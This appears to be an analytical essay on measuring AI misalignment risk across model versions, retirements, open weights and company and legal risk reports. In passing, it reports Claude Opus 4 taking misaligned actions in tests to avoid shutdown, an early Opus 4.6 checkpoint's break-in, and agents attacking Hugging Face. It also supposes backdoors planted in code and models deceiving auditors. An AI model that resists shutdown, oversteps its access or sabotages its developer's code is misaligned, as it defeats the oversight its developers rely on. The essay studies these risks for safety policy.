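Some campaigners want more than continued access. Wu found 976 posts that asked for long-term preservation or independent use, including open weights. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 described a new proposal in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*. OpenAI would publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. It would no longer have to pay to run the model, but it could no longer switch it off.

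### What happens to the stored weights

Retired models aren't necessarily deleted. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. From then on, the promise also covers models with significant internal use, which should include Model 2. Google describes its retired models as permanently deactivated, which means customers can't use them, but Google may still keep the weights.

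Stored weights add use risk only if someone runs them again, whether the developer, an employee or a thief. It would therefore be wrong to count each year in storage as a model-year. If the chance of someone running them is 1 percent a year, and running the model for a year would carry a 0.1 percent risk, a year in storage adds about 0.001 percent.

Retiring a model can also create risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the test left it no other options, it took misaligned actions to avoid shutdown. Anthropic counts this among the safety risks of retiring models, and it preserves weights partly to make retirement less threatening to them. If a model might react this way in real use, the weeks after a retirement notice could be more dangerous than ordinary weeks.

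### Open weights and what downloads measure

Once people have copied a model's weights, its developer can't recall them, even by deleting the original files. The UK's AI Security Institute says this creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse when the model has dangerous capabilities. Misuse is a separate danger from misalignment, but no one can retire every copy of a misaligned open model either.

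*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded them 2.04 billion times, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of those downloads and Meta's Llama models for 476 million.

These numbers are a poor measure of how many copies are running. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from bots and automated software tests. But a company can download a model once and run it on thousands of machines. If it ran 1,000 copies for a year, that one download would produce 8.8 million instance-hours. A test program that downloaded the model 1,000 times and ran it for a minute each time would produce about 17 instance-hours.

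The most-downloaded models aren't the most capable. Pythia-160m, a tiny research model, had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026, while Kimi K2.5, a leading open model released that January, had 11.7 million. Cumulative counts favor older models, though, and Pythia had been available for about three years. Several models from 2023 are still among the most downloaded in their size class, which could reflect past popularity rather than current use.

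Llama gives better evidence that old models persist. Its share of the text that open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. The data covered only the ten most-used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was among them. Yet Llama downloads grew by about 150 million between September 2025 and March 2026, and Llama still accounted for about 10 percent of new derivatives, models that other people make by adapting an existing one.

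Lambert and Brand find that downloads and other measures of use generally show the same trends. Downloads are therefore useful for comparing the popularity of large groups of models, but this finding doesn't provide a way to convert downloads to hours.

Derivatives are hard to count as well. Lambert and Brand identify them from a label naming the parent model, but *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.82 million models in which 96 percent had at least one important label missing or wrong. Derivatives of other derivatives are even harder to trace, and in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 percent of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from the original. How much new version risk a derivative adds depends on its training, as it does for other fine-tuned variants.

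### How soon open models catch up

The gap between open and closed models determines how long a new level of capability stays under the control of developers who can withdraw it. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Other estimates are mostly longer:

- For hacking and other cybersecurity skills, AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.
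- In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in the same field at six to seven months, in a finding listed under Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests, compared with four to six on public ones. Developers can't practise on private tests, so the longer gap may be closer to the truth.

The gap between closed and open models is a gap in capability. If a closed model turned out to be misaligned, an equally capable open model would not necessarily share the problem, unless its developer had trained it on the closed model's outputs. But if the open model were misaligned for a different reason, nobody could stop every copy.

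AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to strengthen their systems using the best closed models. Epoch AI found that even a short delay before users receive a security fix can be dangerous. GLM 5.3, an open model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. People directed that work, so it wasn't misalignment, but a misaligned copy of a model could exploit the same delay.

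### How risk adds up over a long life

How long a model lasts matters less than how its hazard changes over that time. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds up to a cumulative hazard H of 0.03 over 30 years, which gives a cumulative risk of about 3 percent.

Now let the hazard start at the same level, h₀, and decline at a rate k. After t years it is h₀e^(−kt), and the sum over T years is

H = (h₀ / k) × (1 − e^(−kT))

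As T grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so H never exceeds h₀/k. With a starting hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a k of 0.5 a year, the hazard halves about every 1.4 years and H stays below 0.2 percent. Running such a model forever carries the same risk as running it for two years at its starting hazard.

The last column below shows the opposite case, where the hazard grows at a continuous rate of 0.1 a year, or about 10.5 percent annually.

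| Years of use | Constant hazard | Declining hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.18% | 0.65% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.20% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.20% | 17% |
| No end | 100% | 0.20% | 100% |

The three hazards are almost impossible to tell apart in the first year, but after 30 years the highest total is nearly 90 times the lowest.

A declining hazard doesn't always give such a low limit. If it falls from 0.1 percent a year to a floor of 0.01 percent and stays there, the total after 30 years is about 0.48 percent. More than half of that comes from the floor, and the total keeps growing. Even a hazard that approaches zero can add up without limit if it falls slowly enough. One example is a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent divided by (1 + t), where t is time in years, though its total would be only 0.7 percent after a thousand years.

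Version risk, the chance that a model is dangerous, separately caps the total risk from a model that never retires. With a version risk of 1 percent and a 10 percent chance each year that a dangerous model does serious harm, the first-year risk is again 0.1 percent, but the total after 30 years is only 0.96 percent. The yearly hazard falls here only because each harmless year makes it less likely that the model is dangerous.

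That ceiling assumes that safe weights never do serious harm. It doesn't cover a whole family of open models, because people can keep making derivatives with their own flaws.

Retirement makes the most difference when old models pile up. Suppose that a developer releases one model a year for 30 years, and each has an independent hazard that starts at 0.1 percent a year:

| Hazard of each model | Total if each retires after one year | Total if none retires |
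|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.0% | 37% |
| Declining at a rate of 0.5 a year | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Never retiring a model multiplies the risk by about twelve if hazards stay constant and roughly doubles it if they decline. A policy on retirement therefore depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

### Why the hazard might fall

Use of older models usually declines, as it did for GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Llama on OpenRouter. If a dangerous model has the same chance of doing harm in each hour of use, cutting its hours to a tenth also cuts its chance of doing harm in a year to about a tenth, as long as that chance is small.

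Newer models also overtake old ones. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, GPT-4o's November 2024 version scores 129 and GPT-5.5 scores 158. That 29-point gap is more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A misaligned GPT-4o that tried to seize control of a company's computers would face defenders with far better AI than anyone had when GPT-4o was new.

People disagree about how much those defenders help. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware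 gangs can. An old model might therefore remain a threat to a neglected hospital network long after it has lost its chance of taking over a well-defended laboratory.

### Why the hazard might rise

An old model can become riskier even if its weights stay the same, because people can give it new tools and permissions. A model that only answered questions in 2024 might later get a memory, a web browser and permission to run software unattended. Each addition gives it more ways to do harm and more situations that could trigger a hidden flaw. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that the original model rarely showed.

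These changes could outweigh falling use. If hours of use halve each year while new tools double the danger of each hour, the yearly hazard stays constant. If the tools instead triple the danger of each hour every year, the hazard rises by 50 percent a year.

Open models are subject to fewer checks than hosted ones. A developer that hosts an old model can refuse to connect new tools, monitor its actions or shut it down. Someone with open weights can run the model on private machines without any of these controls. Those machines can be ordinary consumer hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best AI models from a year or less earlier.

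The hazard from today's oldest models seems more likely to fall, because better tools can't easily make up for how much weaker GPT-4 is than current systems. This is less clear for a recent open model that can already work as an agent, since small improvements in its tools may let it complete tasks that it almost managed before.

### What evidence would settle it

Downloads and release dates don't show whether the hazard is falling or rising. Finding out would require hosting companies to publish how many hours each model runs at each age, and with what permissions. For open weights on private machines, surveys might at least show whether people use old models as agents or only for routine work such as sorting text.

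Researchers could also test the same weights every year with the latest tools and against the latest defences. If an old model succeeded at simulated sabotage less often each year, its hazard per hour would probably be falling. A rising success rate would mean that new tools were helping the model more than new defences were hindering it. Tests using only the model's original tools would miss that effect.

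EleutherAI recommends auditing old models with newer methods to find out how much misbehaviour the original audits missed, which could show whether the original estimate of version risk was too low. It predicted that newer tests would reveal more misbehaviour in the same model, and found support for this in Anthropic's published model reports. If each new generation of tests kept finding more problems in an old model, its harmless record would deserve less trust. If the tests kept improving but stopped finding anything new, that would be some evidence that few problems remained, although a model good enough at deceiving its testers could produce the same result.

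Such audits need the old weights, which is a reason to preserve a model even after ending its use. Outside researchers often can't get those weights. As of Wu's study in August 2026, OpenAI had never offered a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT, the version thousands of people campaigned to keep. The API version that followed it closed in February. Outside researchers therefore can't run newer tests on the ChatGPT version.

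## What do company risk reports and laws count?

Developers that publish risk assessments and lawmakers who require them have to decide which models each assessment covers and when the next one is due. In doing so, they choose a unit of exposure. Most have chosen models or periods of time, which outsiders can check more easily than hours of use or numbers of copies.

### From one model to a whole company

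Under its earlier safety policy, from October 2024, Anthropic reassessed its models' dangerous capabilities after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with gains in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a ninefold increase in a year as an example of normal progress. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, and if progress doubled in speed, it would take less than four. Unlike a fixed deadline, a trigger based on effective compute makes assessments more frequent when AI advances faster.

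The first report on misalignment risk, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), had a different scope. It assessed the risk as it stood in summer 2025 and focused on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when writing began. By the time the report came out in late October, the company had three newer models.

The pilot also covered later models that were similar enough to Opus 4, under conditions that included the 5 percent limit on fine-tuning. So that the argument could apply to those models too, Anthropic left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's public use, which a new model would lack. The unit was therefore one model together with its close successors.

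On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published a report that covered only Claude Opus 4.6. Its policy at the time required the company to make a case about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic believed that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but found this increasingly hard to show without subjective judgments, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had therefore promised a report on every leading model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Under that rule, a model that was not clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 needed no report, however many people used it.

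Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 warned that the good record of earlier models could not show in advance that all the company's future models would be safe, because that would require each new model to be similar to one with a long record.

Later that month, Anthropic adopted a new policy and published a second report, on its activities as a whole. Anthropic said it had considered all its models, including those it ran only internally. But most of the analysis still concerned Opus 4.6, and the rating was the same as in the one-model report, "very low but not negligible".

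The risk from a whole company can't be lower than the risk from one of its models, but the two can easily get the same verbal rating. If Opus 4.6 had a risk of 0.1 percent and all the company's other models added 0.05 percent, both the model's 0.1 percent and the company's 0.15 percent might count as "very low".

The company-wide report also distinguished two totals, marginal risk and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. For example, five companies like Anthropic, each with a hypothetical risk of 0.2 percent, would together have a risk of about 1 percent if their failures were independent, and 0.2 percent if they all failed together. An absolute rating therefore depends on an assumption about what companies' models have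 in common, even when it describes only one company's practices.

Between the two company-wide reports, Anthropic assessed individual models again:

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and similar successors, as of summer | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Early February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Late February 2026 | The company's activities as a whole | Very low but not negligible |
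| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2, as of 15 July | Low |

The boundary between "very low" and "low" is not sharp. In June, Anthropic described the risk as "low" in the summary of its document on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but "very low" in the body. It corrected the summary on 25 June.

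### What the August report covers

Since July 2026, every company-wide risk report from Anthropic has had a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report covers all models available to the public on that date. It has to include an internal model only if Anthropic uses the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, or decides that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports.

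This gives the report a clear date but makes it less inclusive than the February report, in which Anthropic considered all its internal models. A developer could run ten internal models, each about as risky as one it had already assessed, without having to include any of them in the report. Leaving them out matters little if all ten share the same possible flaws, but much more if their flaws are independent.

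Anthropic published the August report on the 14th with a coverage date of 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filter off* notes. The gap between the two dates is exactly the 30 days allowed. The report leaves out Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic released it after the coverage date.

For misalignment, Anthropic also defined the quantity it was assessing. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes the definition as "expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm induced by misaligned computations produced by covered models". The covered models are Mythos 5 and Model 2.

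A misaligned computation is one that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the document that sets out its intended values). It must also be able to influence the model's output, but it need not be visible to anyone. "Expected" means each possible harm is weighted by its probability, and "unmitigated" means only harm left after Anthropic's countermeasures counts.

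This total, like Nagaraj and Lee's measure for AI agents, adds up correctly even when computations share a flaw, so it doesn't depend on how many releases or copies produced the computations. The method fails for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because two computations that would each cause it don't double the harm.

Mowshowitz accepts that the risk equals this sum but doesn't know how anyone could calculate or use it. Anthropic divides the total into parts and rates them in words instead of calculating it.

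One part comes from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, and another from ways of causing catastrophe beyond the eight that Anthropic analysed. The rest arises naturally and acts through those eight. Anthropic separates this part into known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment, and breaks each down in the same way:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

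The following numbers are invented but roughly follow Anthropic's verbal ratings. Harm is measured in catastrophes, so 0.5 means an even chance of one.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Share not prevented | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.0002 | 10% | 0.00002 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% | 0.5 | 40% | 0.0002 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% | 0.002 | 20% | 0.00004 |

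The total is 0.00026 catastrophes, or about one in 3,800. More than three quarters of it comes from pervasive misalignment, although that is by far the least likely of the three. Anthropic's case for a low total therefore depends heavily on its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

### What the August total leaves out

The definition specifies models but no time period. If a model's expected harm grows steadily with use, two years of service bring four times as much harm as six months. Readers need to know which period Anthropic meant before they can compare its total with a monthly or yearly limit.

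Anthropic assessed only current models. It included the risk that they might corrupt future models, for example by tampering with training data, but not the risk that future models might develop flaws of their own. Mowshowitz thinks risk reports should also project future risk, though he accepts that a 186-page document has to limit its scope.

The total also leaves out damage left behind by older models, which is a more awkward omission. Suppose Opus 4.6 had hidden a backdoor in Anthropic's code in January, and a more capable model used it the following year. Opus 4.6 was not a covered model in August, so the total would exclude the harm from its computations. The later model's use of the backdoor would count only if a later report covered that model.

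The evidence was also incomplete, because Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records from the UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5 when it published the report.

### Why the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain of its arguments, which pointed to a very low risk from the eight pathways, and not because it had counted more models. In its later document on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the new rating and attributed the uncertainty to the recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

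More uncertainty can raise a risk estimate even if no model has become more dangerous. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 3 percent if they are not. With 99 percent confidence in the arguments, the overall risk is about 0.13 percent. With 90 percent confidence, it is 0.39 percent, three times as high.

Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating but points out that it followed from Anthropic's own claims. Anthropic had rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

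The difference between February's "very low" and August's "low" is a poor measure of how fast risk is growing, because the models, the scope and the amount of trust in the evidence all changed between the two reports.

Outside reviewers have also assessed models as of a particular date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning about automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date.

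METR's separate review of the misalignment section had appeared in October. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change during its review.

### Each report starts again

None of Anthropic's risk reports adds the risk it covers to the risk covered in earlier reports. If "low" meant a 0.5 percent risk in each half-year, twenty consecutive reports could all rate the risk as low, and the cumulative risk over those ten years would be 9.5 percent.

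Starting the count again makes sense for some decisions. A company deciding whether to run a model next month should consider the hazard ahead, not hazard that has already passed without harm. But a government needs the sum of the monthly hazards to decide whether to allow ten years of such use. Delayed sabotage complicates both decisions because some of the hazard from past months may still lie ahead.

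Anthropic's policy requires each report to discuss notable changes in safeguards since the last one, and any decisions made in that time to start using a covered model internally. These reviews could reveal that an old rating was too low, but they don't combine the ratings from successive reports into a total.

A risk rating can turn out to have been made without relevant facts. When Anthropic wrote the two February reports, which focused on Opus 4.6, it did not know about the January break-in by an early checkpoint of that model.

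A similar gap affected Anthropic's assessment of biological weapons risk, which concerns misuse by people rather than misalignment. The Next Web reported that filters meant to block help with such weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. In February 2026, during that period, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its safeguards and rated the risk from known kinds of biological weapon "very low but not negligible".

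### What other developers assess

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assesses every leading model it plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only employees will use it. It also reassesses an existing model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as publishing its weights. A minor update needs a new assessment if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

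The unit in OpenAI's framework is roughly a model under particular conditions of use. This captures some increases in risk from use that a count of model versions would miss. But the framework mostly measures capabilities, and a model can become misaligned without becoming more capable.

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, the company reviews the case for safety before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. That version also covers misalignment, with levels for a model's ability to undermine human control.

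Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment was not one of its risk categories, so the number of assessments made under it would not measure exposures to misalignment. Meta did take part in METR's company-wide assessment of internal agents in early 2026.

xAI set a numerical limit in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Its models had to lie in fewer than half of their answers on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The unit here is a test question. A model could pass with a rate of 49 percent, and the result would not show how often it lies in ordinary work or whether any of those lies could lead to a catastrophe.

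### European rules: one model from pretraining onwards

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their providers must assess and reduce that risk.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model. If Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their later updates all came from one pretraining run, they would count as one model despite their different names.

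When another company modifies the model, it usually doesn't create a new one in this sense. As a rough guide, the company becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's limit is far higher than Anthropic's for patches. If fine-tuning takes a tenth of a model's total training computation, Anthropic's old limit of 5 percent of fine-tuning computation would be 0.5 percent of the total, and the EU's limit would be about 67 times as high. The fine-tuning run that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned used 6,000 examples and would fall far below both limits. However, the EU's limit is meant to determine who is legally responsible for a model, not to show whether its alignment has changed.

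A lineage treated as one model can still be assessed more than once. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, requires signatories to assess loss of control, among other risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

Signatories report on a model before placing it on the EU market. They must update the report when they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Reasons could include further training, new tools, a new way of using the model or a serious incident. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

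Under the code, signatories also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. During development, they run lighter tests at points they define by time, computation or stage of training.

The Act covers purely internal use less clearly. Its duties apply mainly when a provider places a model on the market, and its preamble exempts some internal use of ordinary models. The preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but doesn't explain how this applies to a model that never reaches the market.

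### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires reporting both when a model is released and periodically. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

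The law doesn't define a substantial modification. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide what counts as one, so if two companies made the same update, only one of them might have to report it.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. This covers models like Model 2 that have no release date. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't use them to add up risk.

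SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Ten separate incidents that each killed 40 people would not qualify, even if one flaw caused them all. Anthropic uses a broader meaning of catastrophic risk in its policy and handles California's requirements in separate documents.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, under an agreement to amend it to follow California's law closely. The act is due to take effect in January 2027 and will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature originally passed counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and testing, whereas California's law counts only making the model available to others. This difference would have determined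 whether a model like Model 2 counted as deployed.

### The units side by side

| Policy or law | What is assessed | What triggers a new assessment | Internal use | Older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company's models and actions on one date | Three to six months passing, or a significant jump in capability or risk | Models that add significant risk | Included while public, often as a group |
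| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model under particular conditions of use | Release, a major new agent, or a significant change in use or capability | Major agents | Reassessed after significant changes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model that reaches a critical capability level | Release or large-scale internal use | Large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research | No fixed schedule |
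| METR, early 2026 | The agents that a company uses internally | A new assessment period | The main subject | Only if still among the agents assessed |
| EU guidelines and code | A lineage, from pretraining onwards | Release, a material change, or six months for the most capable models | Tests during development; otherwise unclear | Included while on the market |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | Release; every three months for internal use | Summaries sent to the state | No new public report unless substantially modified |

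The number of assessments in a year can't be used as the number of exposures under any of these rules. Anthropic's policy allows it to analyse similar models together, so one report may cover many versions. By contrast, a model on the European market may need several updated reports, even if most of its risk comes from a single pretraining run.

### How a trigger can miss new risk

If a release triggers the assessment, a developer can avoid it in several ways. It can keep the old name for an update, as in effect happened when the sycophantic version of GPT-4o got no name of its own. It can also split a large update into small ones that each stay under the limit, as was possible under Anthropic's old rule.

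A developer can solve this problem by comparing each update with the last model it assessed, because the small changes then add up until they cross the limit. Anthropic does something similar for updates between its regular reports. It compares a new public model with all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, so an unanalysed update can't become the new baseline.

An unreleased model does not set off the trigger, however heavily its developer uses it internally. Anthropic's policy does require the company to publish an analysis of an internal model that poses significantly more risk than any it has analysed before. But the 30-day deadline runs from the day Anthropic decides that a model meets this threshold, not from the day internal use begins, so a slow decision delays the analysis.

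Strict release triggers can also do harm. Suppose a model has a hazard of 0.02 percent a week, and an update would halve it. If the developer must spend four weeks assessing the update first, the delay adds 0.04 percentage points of risk. The assessment is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much risk from bad updates. The EU's code reduces the problem by allowing lighter assessments for models that are about as safe as one already assessed, or safer.

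A periodic trigger doesn't depend on names or releases, but it can miss what happens between reports. After the August report, Anthropic had until mid-February 2027 to publish the next one. A change made on 16 July 2026 could therefore go seven months without a full assessment, unless it was large enough to require an earlier update. A risky internal project that ran from August to December might be reported only as a past change in practice, because it would have ended before the next coverage date.

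Developers also choose the date, so a company could publish just before a major launch, or suspend a risky use of its models until the coverage date had passed. There is no evidence that an AI developer has done either, but banks have long done something similar by reducing their borrowing at the end of a quarter, when they have to report it. To prevent this, regulators could ask AI developers for the highest or average level of use during the period, as well as the level on the final day.

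## How far apart are the totals when one developer's year is counted in each unit?

Anthropic is a convenient test case because it publishes a list of its models and their release and retirement dates. The records don't include a probability of catastrophe, so the counts below come from Anthropic but the probabilities are invented.

### The February 2026 inventory

One of the two model lists in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report names all Claude models by release date. It has 19 entries, from Claude 1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it groups versions inconsistently. Claude 1.0 to 1.3 share one entry and the versions of Claude Instant share another, although customers could request these models under seven names in total. Two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 have separate entries despite sharing a version number. Counting every name that customers could request would raise the total from 19 to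 24.

By late February, Anthropic had also retired ten of the 19 models from its own API.

The other list sorts models into eight rows by their use and capability:

| Row | What Anthropic reported about alignment |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Broadly reassuring |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Broadly reassuring |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Broadly reassuring |
| Legacy models | Varies |
| Claude Gov | Sonnet 4.5 version evaluated, others unknown |
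| Other fine-tuned models | Not evaluated |
| Internal models | Most relevant one discussed in the report |
| Small public models for narrow purposes | Not evaluated |

The small models in the last row do jobs such as detecting misuse. Anthropic noted that several rows contain many models, and that many of these pose little risk almost regardless of their alignment, because they are weak or hardly used. Giving each row the same hazard would make no sense, since a row can represent one model or hundreds.

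### What Anthropic released in 2026

Most of the following dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The date for Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, is that of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic announced the 5.2 models on 9 November.

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 |
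| 28 May | Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

The table contains 16 names but only 13 sets of weights, because each Fable model shares its weights with the Mythos model of the same number. The general public could use 12 of those sets, all except Mythos Preview. These 12 belong to four product lines (Opus, Sonnet, Haiku, and Fable with Mythos) and to two generations, going by the first digit of the version number.

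Version numbers are a poor guide to how much is new. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, even though the first digit changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of a new large language model, although 5.1 looks like the number of a small update.

Outsiders can't reliably count lineages either. One clue is a model's training data cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists the cutoff as August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It is June 2026 for the four models that Anthropic's *Models overview* listed as current in October, including Fable 5.1 and Haiku 5.5.

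There could be more or fewer lineages than the three these dates suggest. Models with the same date can come from separate pretraining runs, and a small model like Haiku 5.5 probably didn't start from the same weights as a large one like Fable 5.1. A developer can also continue training an old model on newer data, so two dates can belong to one lineage. Only Anthropic knows how many large pretraining runs its 2026 models came from.

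### How long the models were in service

A count of releases gives the same weight to a model launched in February as to one launched in November. It also doesn't reflect interruptions in access. For example, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launching them, and restored it on 1 July.

The 12 publicly available sets of weights will have been in service for a total of about 5.8 model-years in 2026, based on the release dates and Anthropic's retirement dates. This estimate excludes the 19 days of the suspension and assumes that every model without a fixed retirement date stays in service until the end of December.

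Ten older models add another 5.0 model-years. Opus 3 contributes only a few days because it left the API on 5 January, while Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 contribute a full year each. Counting only the year's releases therefore leaves out nearly half of the service time.

Even this total covers only the platforms that Anthropic operates. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives 23 August as the shutdown date for Claude Haiku 3, four months after Anthropic retired the model on its own platforms. Those months would add a third of a model-year, although only existing customers could use the model on Google Cloud. The amount of work the models did in any of this time is unknown.

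### The same year in different units

The rest of the example uses a simplified developer instead of Anthropic. This developer has two lineages and makes six releases from each in a year, twelve in all. It also keeps eight older models in service, so its inventory has 20 entries. Unless stated otherwise, a dangerous model is certain to do catastrophic harm within the year.

| What is counted | Assumed risk | Total for the year |
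|---|---|---|
| 2 lineages | 0.5% each | 1.0% |
| 12 releases, as if independent | 0.5% each | 5.8% |
| 20 inventory entries, as if independent | 0.5% each | 9.5% |
| 12 releases, as if independent | 0.4% plus 0.05% each | 5.3% |
| **2 lineages and 12 releases** | **0.4% per lineage plus 0.05% per release** | **1.4%** |
| The same, plus 8 older models | A fifth of their risk at launch remains | 1.5% |
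| The same 2 lineages and 12 releases, plus 1 internal model | Another 0.45% | 1.8% |
| 60 million instance-hours on the 12 releases | Same version risks as in the bold row; 1 in 10 million use risk per hour | 1.0% |
| The same hours, as if independent | 0.45% of 1 in 10 million per hour | 2.7% |

The first three totals all use 0.5 percent per unit, yet the largest is nearly ten times the smallest. A correct conversion would keep the lineages' total of 1.0 percent, which works out to about 0.08 percent for each of the twelve releases, or about 0.05 percent for each of the 20 entries.

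### Separating shared risk from new risk

The total in bold counts each lineage's shared risk only once. Each lineage has a 0.4 percent chance of a dangerous flaw from its original training, and each release has a 0.05 percent chance of acquiring a new one. The chance of a year without harm is 0.996² × 0.9995¹², or about 0.986, so the cumulative risk is about 1.4 percent.

A single release has a risk of about 0.45 percent, because it could have either kind of flaw. Treating all twelve releases as independent at that level gives a total of 5.3 percent. Counting the 0.4 percent twelve times instead of twice adds about four percentage points, even though each release is no more dangerous than before.

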